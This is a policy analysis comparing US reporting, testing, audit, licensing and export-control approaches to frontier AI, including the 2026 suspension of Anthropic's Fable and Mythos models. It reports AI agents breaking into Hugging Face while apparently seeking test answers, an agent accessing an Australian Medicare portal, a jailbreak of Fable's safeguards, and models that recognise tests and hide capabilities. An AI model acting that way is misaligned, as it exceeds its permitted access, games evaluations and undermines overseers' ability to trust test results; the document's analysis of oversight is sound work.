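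The Senate bill would ban developers from releasing a model unless they cooperated with testing. Unlike a licensing law, it sets no standard that the model must meet, so a developer could release a model that did very badly on every test. The Department of Energy would send the developer a formal report on the risks, but the developer could ignore it.

The bill also doesn't specify how long the tests may take. A developer could hand over everything by Monday and argue that it was free to release the model on Tuesday, before anyone had tested it. Officials could also hold up a release for months by repeatedly asking for more documents. A fixed period, like the 30-day maximum in the voluntary federal review, would solve both problems.

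### Who checks the company's work?

Illinois will be the first state to require an outside check. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk.

From 1 January 2028, SB 315 requires companies above both the compute and revenue thresholds in California's SB 53 to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's findings. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

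The auditor mainly judges whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks and public reports. That section lists the subjects a framework must cover, including how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, but leaves the methods to the company. A company could therefore pass the audit by promising very little and doing all of it.

Illinois auditors will also work under tight restrictions. A company may make them read everything on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. State officials have a right only to the redacted report, whereas California's attorney general could have demanded the full one under SB 1047. Because the audit happens once a year, a company could release a model in January and sell it for months before an auditor looked at how the company had assessed it.

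Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That description is accurate but incomplete, because SB 315 provides for verification of the company's conduct, not the model's safety.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover both testing and audits, at least for the largest companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day. It grew out of a discussion draft that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed within hours of its release in June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

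The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer:

- Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and tell the Department of Commerce about serious incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer must also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year. This tier covers companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years.
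- A "very large" developer must also hire a verifier that holds a federal licence. The equivalent figures are $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending.

The audit for large developers is much like the one in Illinois. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework itself is good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Commerce would also write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law, so a company could no longer pass by promising very little.

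A verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the company and Commerce at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to get a bad finding softened before officials see it. The company would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. The bill does not expressly require the company to carry out the verifier's recommendations, although Commerce might be able to require this in its rules. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

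The tiers have an odd gap. A developer has to exceed both the revenue and spending figures to reach a higher tier, so a research company that spent $5 billion on training but sold no products would fall in the lowest one and need no framework, auditor or verifier. SB 315 has a similar gap because its heavier duties depend on revenue. Revenue is a sensible test of whether a company can afford an audit, but spending $5 billion also shows that it can.

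Commerce could raise the bill's thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. The example of GPT-5 suggests that officials may well need a lower compute threshold.

In its original form, the FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. If Congress had passed that version before 2028, it could have cancelled the Illinois audits before any took place. Trahan's reported rewrite would leave stronger state laws in place. Illinois will accept a federal audit instead of its own if the federal requirements are at least as strict.

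| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Who tests the model? | Who checks the company? | What has to happen before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The developer | The Commission, if it chooses | Notice to the Commission |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer | An annual auditor | An assessment by the developer |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Proposed | The Department of Energy | The Department of Energy | Taking part in the programme |
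| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | The developer, as its framework provides | An annual auditor | A public report, by release day |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | The developer, under federal minimum rules | An annual auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest | A public report, by release day |

Only the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would routinely entitle officials to the model itself before its release, and even then they might not have finished test results. A better law would require developers to give officials the full results a week or two before release. This would place very little burden on a careful developer, who would already have them.

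### Would these duties have caught the incidents of 2026?

Neither the order nor BIS's quarterly rule expressly covered incidents. If the rule had been in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, BIS would have had to rely on its questions about red-team tests to learn of the break-in. The break-in surely counts as a result of the test, but OpenAI could have reported the scores and left it out.

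The answers would also have come late. If BIS had sent its questions on 15 July, the answers would have been due on 14 August, weeks after Hugging Face had told the public. The rule's catch-all topic, on other matters of national security, might have made OpenAI describe the attack in more detail, but it would not have produced an earlier warning.

A duty to test wouldn't have prevented the attack either, because OpenAI was already testing and the attack arose from that testing. Testers often have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so more compulsory tests would create more opportunities for this kind of accident. The Department of Energy could have a similar accident if it ran such tests itself.

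A testing law therefore needs rules on containment. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill mentions containment protocols only as recommendations that the department would develop from its test data. SB 1047 handled containment better. Its pre-release assessment did not apply to models in training or evaluation, but developers had to have security protections in place and be able to shut a model down before they began training it, so those protections would have covered later tests.

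The laws also differ on whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack afterwards. Illinois, whose lawmakers finished their bill before the attack, requires a report on loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury, as California's SB 53 does. Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control must be reported even if nobody gets hurt, and so must theft of a model's weights. SB 1047 would have required a report on a critical failure of a developer's controls if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack met that test, but it would have had less room to argue than it has under SB 53.

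The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers only after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. If OpenAI had not known earlier, an on-time report would have reached officials at about the same time as the news. Nobody was watching the test closely enough to notice the break-in. The bill's licensed verifiers would have to assess how a company monitors risks, which might have helped more than a short deadline.

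In the second incident, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government learned of this in September. A 72-hour reporting rule would have cut the delay from about three months to a few days if the developer knew in June, but it would not have shortened the delay if the developer found out only in September.

The 2023 duty would probably not have covered the Medicare access unless it happened during a red-team test. Even then, BIS might have learned of it in mid-August, and the confidentiality rule in section 705 would have stopped BIS from telling Australia without a decision by the President.

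American incident laws have the same weakness when the victim is abroad. Companies report to an American agency, which has no duty to pass the warning on. The simplest remedy would be to require the developer to tell the owner of the affected system, as companies must already tell customers about many data breaches. This would have helped both Hugging Face and Australia, if the developer had known about the incident.

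Tests might have given some warning of both incidents. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy would look for signs that a model "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which describes both events well. The bill defines such incidents in great detail but does not require anyone to report them.

### Are the tests good enough to require?

There is no agreed way to test a frontier model, and fixed tests go out of date. A law that required today's tests would soon make companies spend time on useless ones.

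How much a test's flaws matter depends on what officials do with the results. If officials can block a release over a bad score, a flawed test can keep a useful model off the market or let a dangerous one through with official approval. If the results only inform officials, a flawed test wastes some money and might mislead them. The case for requiring imperfect tests is therefore quite strong as long as nobody treats them as pass-or-fail.

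Running tests would also teach officials how to test. Hawley and Blumenthal describe their programme as a way to collect data for Congress, and it would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But the Department of Energy would have only 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing. It could spend 90 of those days setting up the programme, leaving about nine months of results. That seems too little evidence for such a big decision, though the department would have to update its plan every year.

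Supporters of SB 1047 thought waiting was the greater danger. After the veto, the office of Sen. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, published a statement in which Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said that catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly". The possibility that threats could emerge quickly is a good reason to start testing early, but it isn't a reason to trust the test results.

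In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He was right about the smaller models, as the biology models show. But this supports adding a lower threshold, not leaving the largest models untested. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

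False assurance is a more serious problem for audits. Few people who read that a company passed its annual safety audit will realise the auditor checked only whether the company followed its own plan and published the right documents. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would give an opinion on the plan itself, but they would have to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. Nobody has a reliable way to measure either, so an honest verifier would often have to say it couldn't tell. The bill does at least require verifiers to describe any limits on their assessment.

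### Models that know they are being tested

A capable model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide what it can do. Testing could then be worse than useless, because the most deceptive model would get the best results. Hawley and Blumenthal anticipated this problem by including a model "hiding its true capabilities and objectives" in their bill's definition of "scheming behavior". But the department would still need tests that the model could not recognise.

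The Hugging Face attack is mild evidence against the strongest form of this worry. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to their test, so they seem to have recognised that they were being tested, and they still behaved badly. Tests can therefore catch some misbehaviour even in models that recognise them, though good behaviour in a test doesn't show that a model will continue to behave well.

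Lawmakers should not let testing replace incident reports, because the reports can reveal unexpected problems that arise outside the conditions testers chose. The FRONTIER Act would require both incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Its verifiers would also have to file a report within seven days if new information undermined an earlier finding. Under the Illinois law, a new problem might have to wait for the next annual audit.

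### What would it cost?

Audit fees would be small for the companies concerned. A developer that only just qualified as "large" under the FRONTIER Act would be spending about $333 million a year on AI, and a $3 million audit would add less than 1 per cent to that.

Delaying a release would cost much more. If a new model would earn $1 billion a year, releasing it a month late means about $83 million less revenue that year. This is a fair objection to any scheme in which officials start testing only after the company has finished, but testing at the same time as the company would avoid most of the delay.

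Mandatory testing would also create a security risk. The Department of Energy could ask for the model weights of every leading American developer, and a thief who broke into one system might get all of them. The department guards nuclear weapons secrets, so it is better placed than most agencies to protect the weights. It could reduce the risk further by testing models on the developers' own machines wherever possible. Auditors need less access. Restrictions on them, such as the ban on note-taking in Illinois, protect companies' secrets but also make it easier for an auditor to miss something.

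### Who pays the auditor?

In Illinois, the company will choose its auditor, pay the fee and decide whether to hire the same firm the next year. The ban on paying for a particular result stops the crudest kind of bribery, but an auditor could still go easy on a client to keep the work. Very few companies will need these audits, so losing one client could badly hurt an auditing firm.

The FRONTIER Act would do more to keep its verifiers independent. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose where their money came from. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved lacked adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. That exception would give verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office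 would also report each year on whether the verifiers were independent.

The bill weakens this incentive, though, by protecting verifiers from lawsuits. If a model that a verifier had approved caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. This protection makes some sense, because one catastrophe could bankrupt any auditing firm, and without it perhaps nobody would apply for a licence. But it leaves careless verifiers with little to fear from anyone except Commerce. SB 1047 would at least have let California's attorney general seek fines from auditors who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly.

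The most direct way to stop a company from rewarding a lenient auditor with another year's work is for the government to choose the auditor and bill the company. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act's sponsors took this approach. Illinois will start charging large developers for the cost of administering its law on 1 January 2027, so it could collect audit fees in much the same way.

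## What would licensing add, and what would it cost?

A licensing law would bar a developer from training, releasing or exporting a model until the government agreed, whereas a reporting duty lets the developer go ahead unless officials can use another law to stop it. Licensing would give the government a dependable way to keep a dangerous model off the market, but safe models would also have to wait for a decision.

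Licensing also moves the burden of proof from the government to the developer. Suppose a developer's tests leave real doubt about whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Under a reporting duty, an official who wants to stop the release has to find a suitable statute and gather evidence before the release date. Under licensing, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, and an unconvinced official can refuse the license. Tests of new models often leave such doubt, so the burden of proof could decide many cases.

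Licensing would keep a model off the market until the agency approved it, so an unread application would block even a safe model. Under a reporting-only duty, the model comes out on time even if it is dangerous and nobody at the agency has read the report.

Lawmakers can soften this with a deadline. Under American drug law, a company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. An AI law could treat a model as approved if the agency doesn't object within 30 days. That would protect developers from slow officials, but an overworked agency would approve models it had never examined.

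### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page plan for licensing, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, in September 2023, about seven weeks before Biden signed his order. They wanted an independent oversight body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for managing risks, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

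Licensing had some support in the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Blumenthal's subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability.

The licensing framework would have covered more models than Biden's order, including GPT-4 and facial recognition systems. GPT-4 used about a fifth of the computation that triggered a report under the order, and facial recognition systems use far less.

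The senators did not specify whether a company would need one licence for all its work or a separate licence for each model. Most of their conditions concern programmes that a company maintains, which suggests one licence for the whole company, like a bank's charter. Such a licence would be much lighter than drug approval, because officials would not have to approve each model. If the developer in the earlier example already had one, it could have released its model on 1 December without asking anyone, though officials could have threatened to revoke the licence.

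They also did not say how much risk would justify refusing a licence. Their more cautious 2025 bill requires developers to take part in government testing and leaves licensing as an option for later.

### Licences to export model weights

The federal government came closest to a general licensing rule for large models in January 2025, when the Biden administration published an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It mainly restricted exports of advanced chips, but it also required licences to export the weights of certain closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with at least 10^26 operations.

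This was essentially the same number as in the 2023 order, but it triggered a much heavier duty. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, companies could not have exported these weights to countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could have stored them, in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting.

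Under the 2023 order, a developer with poor security only had to describe it accurately. The export rule would have made good security a condition of moving the weights abroad. One of the main attractions of licensing is that officials can set a minimum standard like this and refuse anyone who falls short.

The rule exempted models with published weights, and closed models less powerful than the best published model. A company would have needed a licence to keep a copy of its most powerful model in a data centre in India, but not to publish the same weights online, where anyone in China could download them. Publishing weights is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse, but the rule exempted it because export law generally does not cover published information.

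A licence to export weights is also different from a licence to release a model. An American developer could have trained a model in the United States and sold access to it abroad while keeping the weights on its own machines.

BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025 as too complex and bureaucratic. Seven Republican senators had argued that it would drive foreign buyers to cheap Chinese substitutes. Most of the dispute was about chips, so the decision is weak evidence about whether licences for model weights could work. Only one public model, Grok 3, was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by then.

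A badly chosen threshold would have done more harm under licensing than under the reporting duty. A weak model trained with just over 10^26 operations could have been kept out of foreign data centres, while a better model trained with less computation could have been sent almost anywhere.

### How Washington stopped two models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a way round Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government heard about it.

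On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to ensure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

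Officials and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the danger. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that every other model the company tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

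Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. It also said that government testers had examined its old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which would support its account. But officials published no evidence of their own, so outsiders can't tell how much the shutdown reduced the danger.

On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

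### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick relied on export law, which does allow the government to require licences. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, he cited two provisions:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security;
- a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

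The second provision is tied to particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country, including close allies.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A user in Paris who asks Fable a question receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's machines. BIS had published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of software as outside its export rules. The House had voted for the Remote Access Security Act five months earlier, which suggests most members thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

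For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce had to show that Anthropic was "releasing" controlled technology to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. The rule on releases covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers run. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers. That reply looks weak because the rule excludes object code even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

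Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that some of the models' answers might be controlled technology if they contained information necessary for building a cyber weapon. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

Commerce therefore had a good case for controlling copies of the weights but a poor one for controlling ordinary use. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, leaving little for the court to decide.

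### What the suspension shows

The government can stop a model quickly without a licensing system if it is willing to stretch an existing law. It acted three days after the release. Trump's order on voluntary reviews, signed ten days before the letter, disclaimed mandatory licensing, but that disclaimer did not limit Commerce's separate powers under export law.

The export control cut off American users only because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and wanted the model withdrawn from everyone. A developer that had already verified its customers could have cut off foreign users and kept selling to Americans, including any American criminals. Export controls would be even less effective against a model whose weights were already public.

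The order also came after the release, when customers had begun to rely on the models. A licensing agency would have reviewed the safeguards before the release. It might still have missed the jailbreak, since Anthropic, two governments and several outside groups had already spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards by then. A licence would therefore need to be revocable, with clear rules about which kinds of discovery justify revoking it.

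Nobody had agreed on such rules in June. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted process for judging these risks and no proportionate remedies. For example, officials could have given Anthropic a week to fix the filter or limited Fable's access to security tasks. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Officials could use a scale like this to decide when to act, but the companies they regulate should not have the final say over it.

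The suspension also made cooperation with the government less voluntary. Anthropic promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models, and OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman complained on X about "the government picking the customers". The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress consider how such orders affect companies' compliance with the voluntary review. A company that fears an 18-day shutdown has good reason to show officials its model early, but also has reason not to tell them about a problem it discovers later.

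### Asking a judge to halt a model

Anthropic has proposed a more orderly way to stop a release. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that the company had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the details. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

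Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to issue the ban, and no other part of the government could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell Commerce about any such risk.

This is an emergency power, so the developer can release its model unless a judge blocks the release. The government still has to bring the case and carry the burden of proof. But officials would at least know which law to use and what they had to prove, which they do not under a reporting duty alone.

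Commerce would probably have lost if it had asked a judge to halt Fable based on the evidence now public. A few software flaws that weaker models could also find fall far short of an imminent billion-dollar disaster. Losing would have been the correct result if Anthropic's account is right, but if Sacks was right, officials would have needed to show the judge much more than they have made public.

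The word "imminent" is the weakest part of the proposal. A model that gives many people slightly better help with pathogens may never pose an imminent risk that anyone can prove, yet it could lead to a disaster years later. "Foreseeable" alone would be a better test for models whose developers plan to release them openly, because a court can't halt those models once the weights are public.

According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, the policy framework behind the draft would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A company with a research budget that large would therefore be covered even if it had no products, unlike under the heavier tiers of the FRONTIER Act.

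The draft would override some state laws, and the company that wrote it has a stake in its own regulation. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### When is a delay worth it?

The main argument for licensing is that some harms cannot be undone. A court can fine a company after a disaster, but it can't bring back the dead or recall published weights. Licensing also requires someone to make a decision on a particular day and take responsibility for it, whereas under a reporting duty, several officials can read an alarming report and each assume that another will act.

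Licensing would also help a developer that wants to be careful. Currently, a less careful rival can launch first if the developer delays a release to fix a problem. The rival would gain less by rushing if both needed a licence.

A rough calculation shows when the delay pays for itself. Take the earlier figure of about $83 million in lost sales for a month's delay, and suppose the review catches half of all dangerous models. The wait is worthwhile if:

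probability that the model is dangerous × 0.5 × damage > $83 million

If a dangerous model would cause $100 billion in damage, the review pays for itself when more than about one model in 600 is dangerous. If the damage would be only $1 billion, more than one model in six would have to be. Lost sales are an imperfect measure of the review's cost, because customers may buy the model later but lose its benefits while they wait. On these figures, though, licensing seems to make sense only for extreme harms, and cheaper remedies such as fines and lawsuits seem better for the rest.

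Nobody knows the true probability, so a supporter and an opponent of licensing may both be reasoning well and disagree only about whether one model in 600 is too high or too low.

### Who would bear the cost?

Flawed tests would do much more damage under licensing than under a reporting duty. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. For each dangerous model it caught, it would flag about 11 safe ones. The developers of those safe models would face some extra questions under a reporting duty, but under licensing they could lose months of sales while officials, who may know less than the developers do, worked out which flagged model was dangerous.

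Delay hurts newcomers most. During the June suspension Anthropic could still sell its older models, while a start-up with one product would have had nothing to sell. Established companies can also afford specialist lawyers, and a slow licensing office protects their existing products from new competition. Exempting small developers would help, but a start-up that trains a model above 10^26 operations is the kind of developer a licensing law would be meant to cover.

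Developers of open-weight models would face a harder problem. Anthropic answered the June complaint by adding a filter to its service within weeks. A developer that has published its weights can't do this, and anyone can remove the model's safeguards cheaply. If a licence required safeguards that people couldn't remove, no developer could openly release a model with dangerous abilities. That may be the right result for a model that could help cause a pandemic. The requirement would achieve much less if a foreign developer had already published an equally capable model. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could reproduce the demonstration that had alarmed officials about Fable.

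Foreign customers may also turn to other suppliers if the US government can cut them off without warning. After the suspension, a Japanese laboratory advertised a model free from "the risk of export controls", according to an analysis in Lawfare. An article from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reported anger in Europe and gains for Chinese competitors. A rival's advertisement doesn't show that many customers left, but companies have good reason to avoid depending on a service they could suddenly lose. A licensing system with predictable rules would worry them less than the June letter did.

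The danger of political misuse is the most convincing objection to licensing. In February and March 2026 Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. In August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled the designation unlawful and called the government's evidence "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate", according to Axios (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

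The June letter arrived while that case was still in court, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Amazon's report gave officials a genuine reason to worry, but without a published standard, nobody outside the government could tell whether they had acted out of spite. An administration with a licensing office could delay a critic's product by asking for more documents, and such a delay is much harder to challenge than an open ban.

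Supporters of licensing can reply that the government punished Anthropic without a licensing law. A statute with clear standards would let judges check a refusal against those standards. But six months passed between the first designation and Lin's ruling. A developer that waited that long for a judge to overturn a refusal would lose about $500 million on a model worth $1 billion a year. Any licensing law would need short deadlines, written reasons and a fast appeal, and it should stop officials from using other laws to avoid these requirements.

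### One model under three laws

The table uses the earlier example of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that its developer wants to release on 1 December. It assumes that the developer finishes testing on 28 November and that the model would earn $1 billion a year. The reporting column uses BIS's 2024 proposal. The other two columns describe hypothetical laws that keep BIS's quarterly notices. The testing law requires full results two weeks before release, and the licensing law gives an agency 60 days to decide.

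| | Reporting | Testing | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the state learn of the planned run? | 15 April | 15 April | 15 April |
| What does it learn about dangerous abilities? | The results of any tests the developer chose to run | The results of required tests | The results of required tests and the developer's case for release |
| When does it have the full results? | 14 February, 75 days after release | 28 November, 14 days before release | 28 November, up to 60 days before release |
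| Who checks them? | Nobody outside the company | Government testers or an independent auditor | The licensing agency |
| Who can stop the release? | The developer, or officials using another law | The developer, or officials using another law once it has handed over the results | The developer or the agency |
| What happens if officials do nothing? | The release goes ahead | The release goes ahead | The model stays off the market |
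| When is the earliest release? | 1 December | 12 December | 27 January, if the agency takes all 60 days |
| What does it cost the developer? | About $670,000 a year in staff time, on a high estimate | The tests, perhaps $3 million for an audit, and about $30 million in lost sales | The tests, the application, and about $156 million in lost sales |
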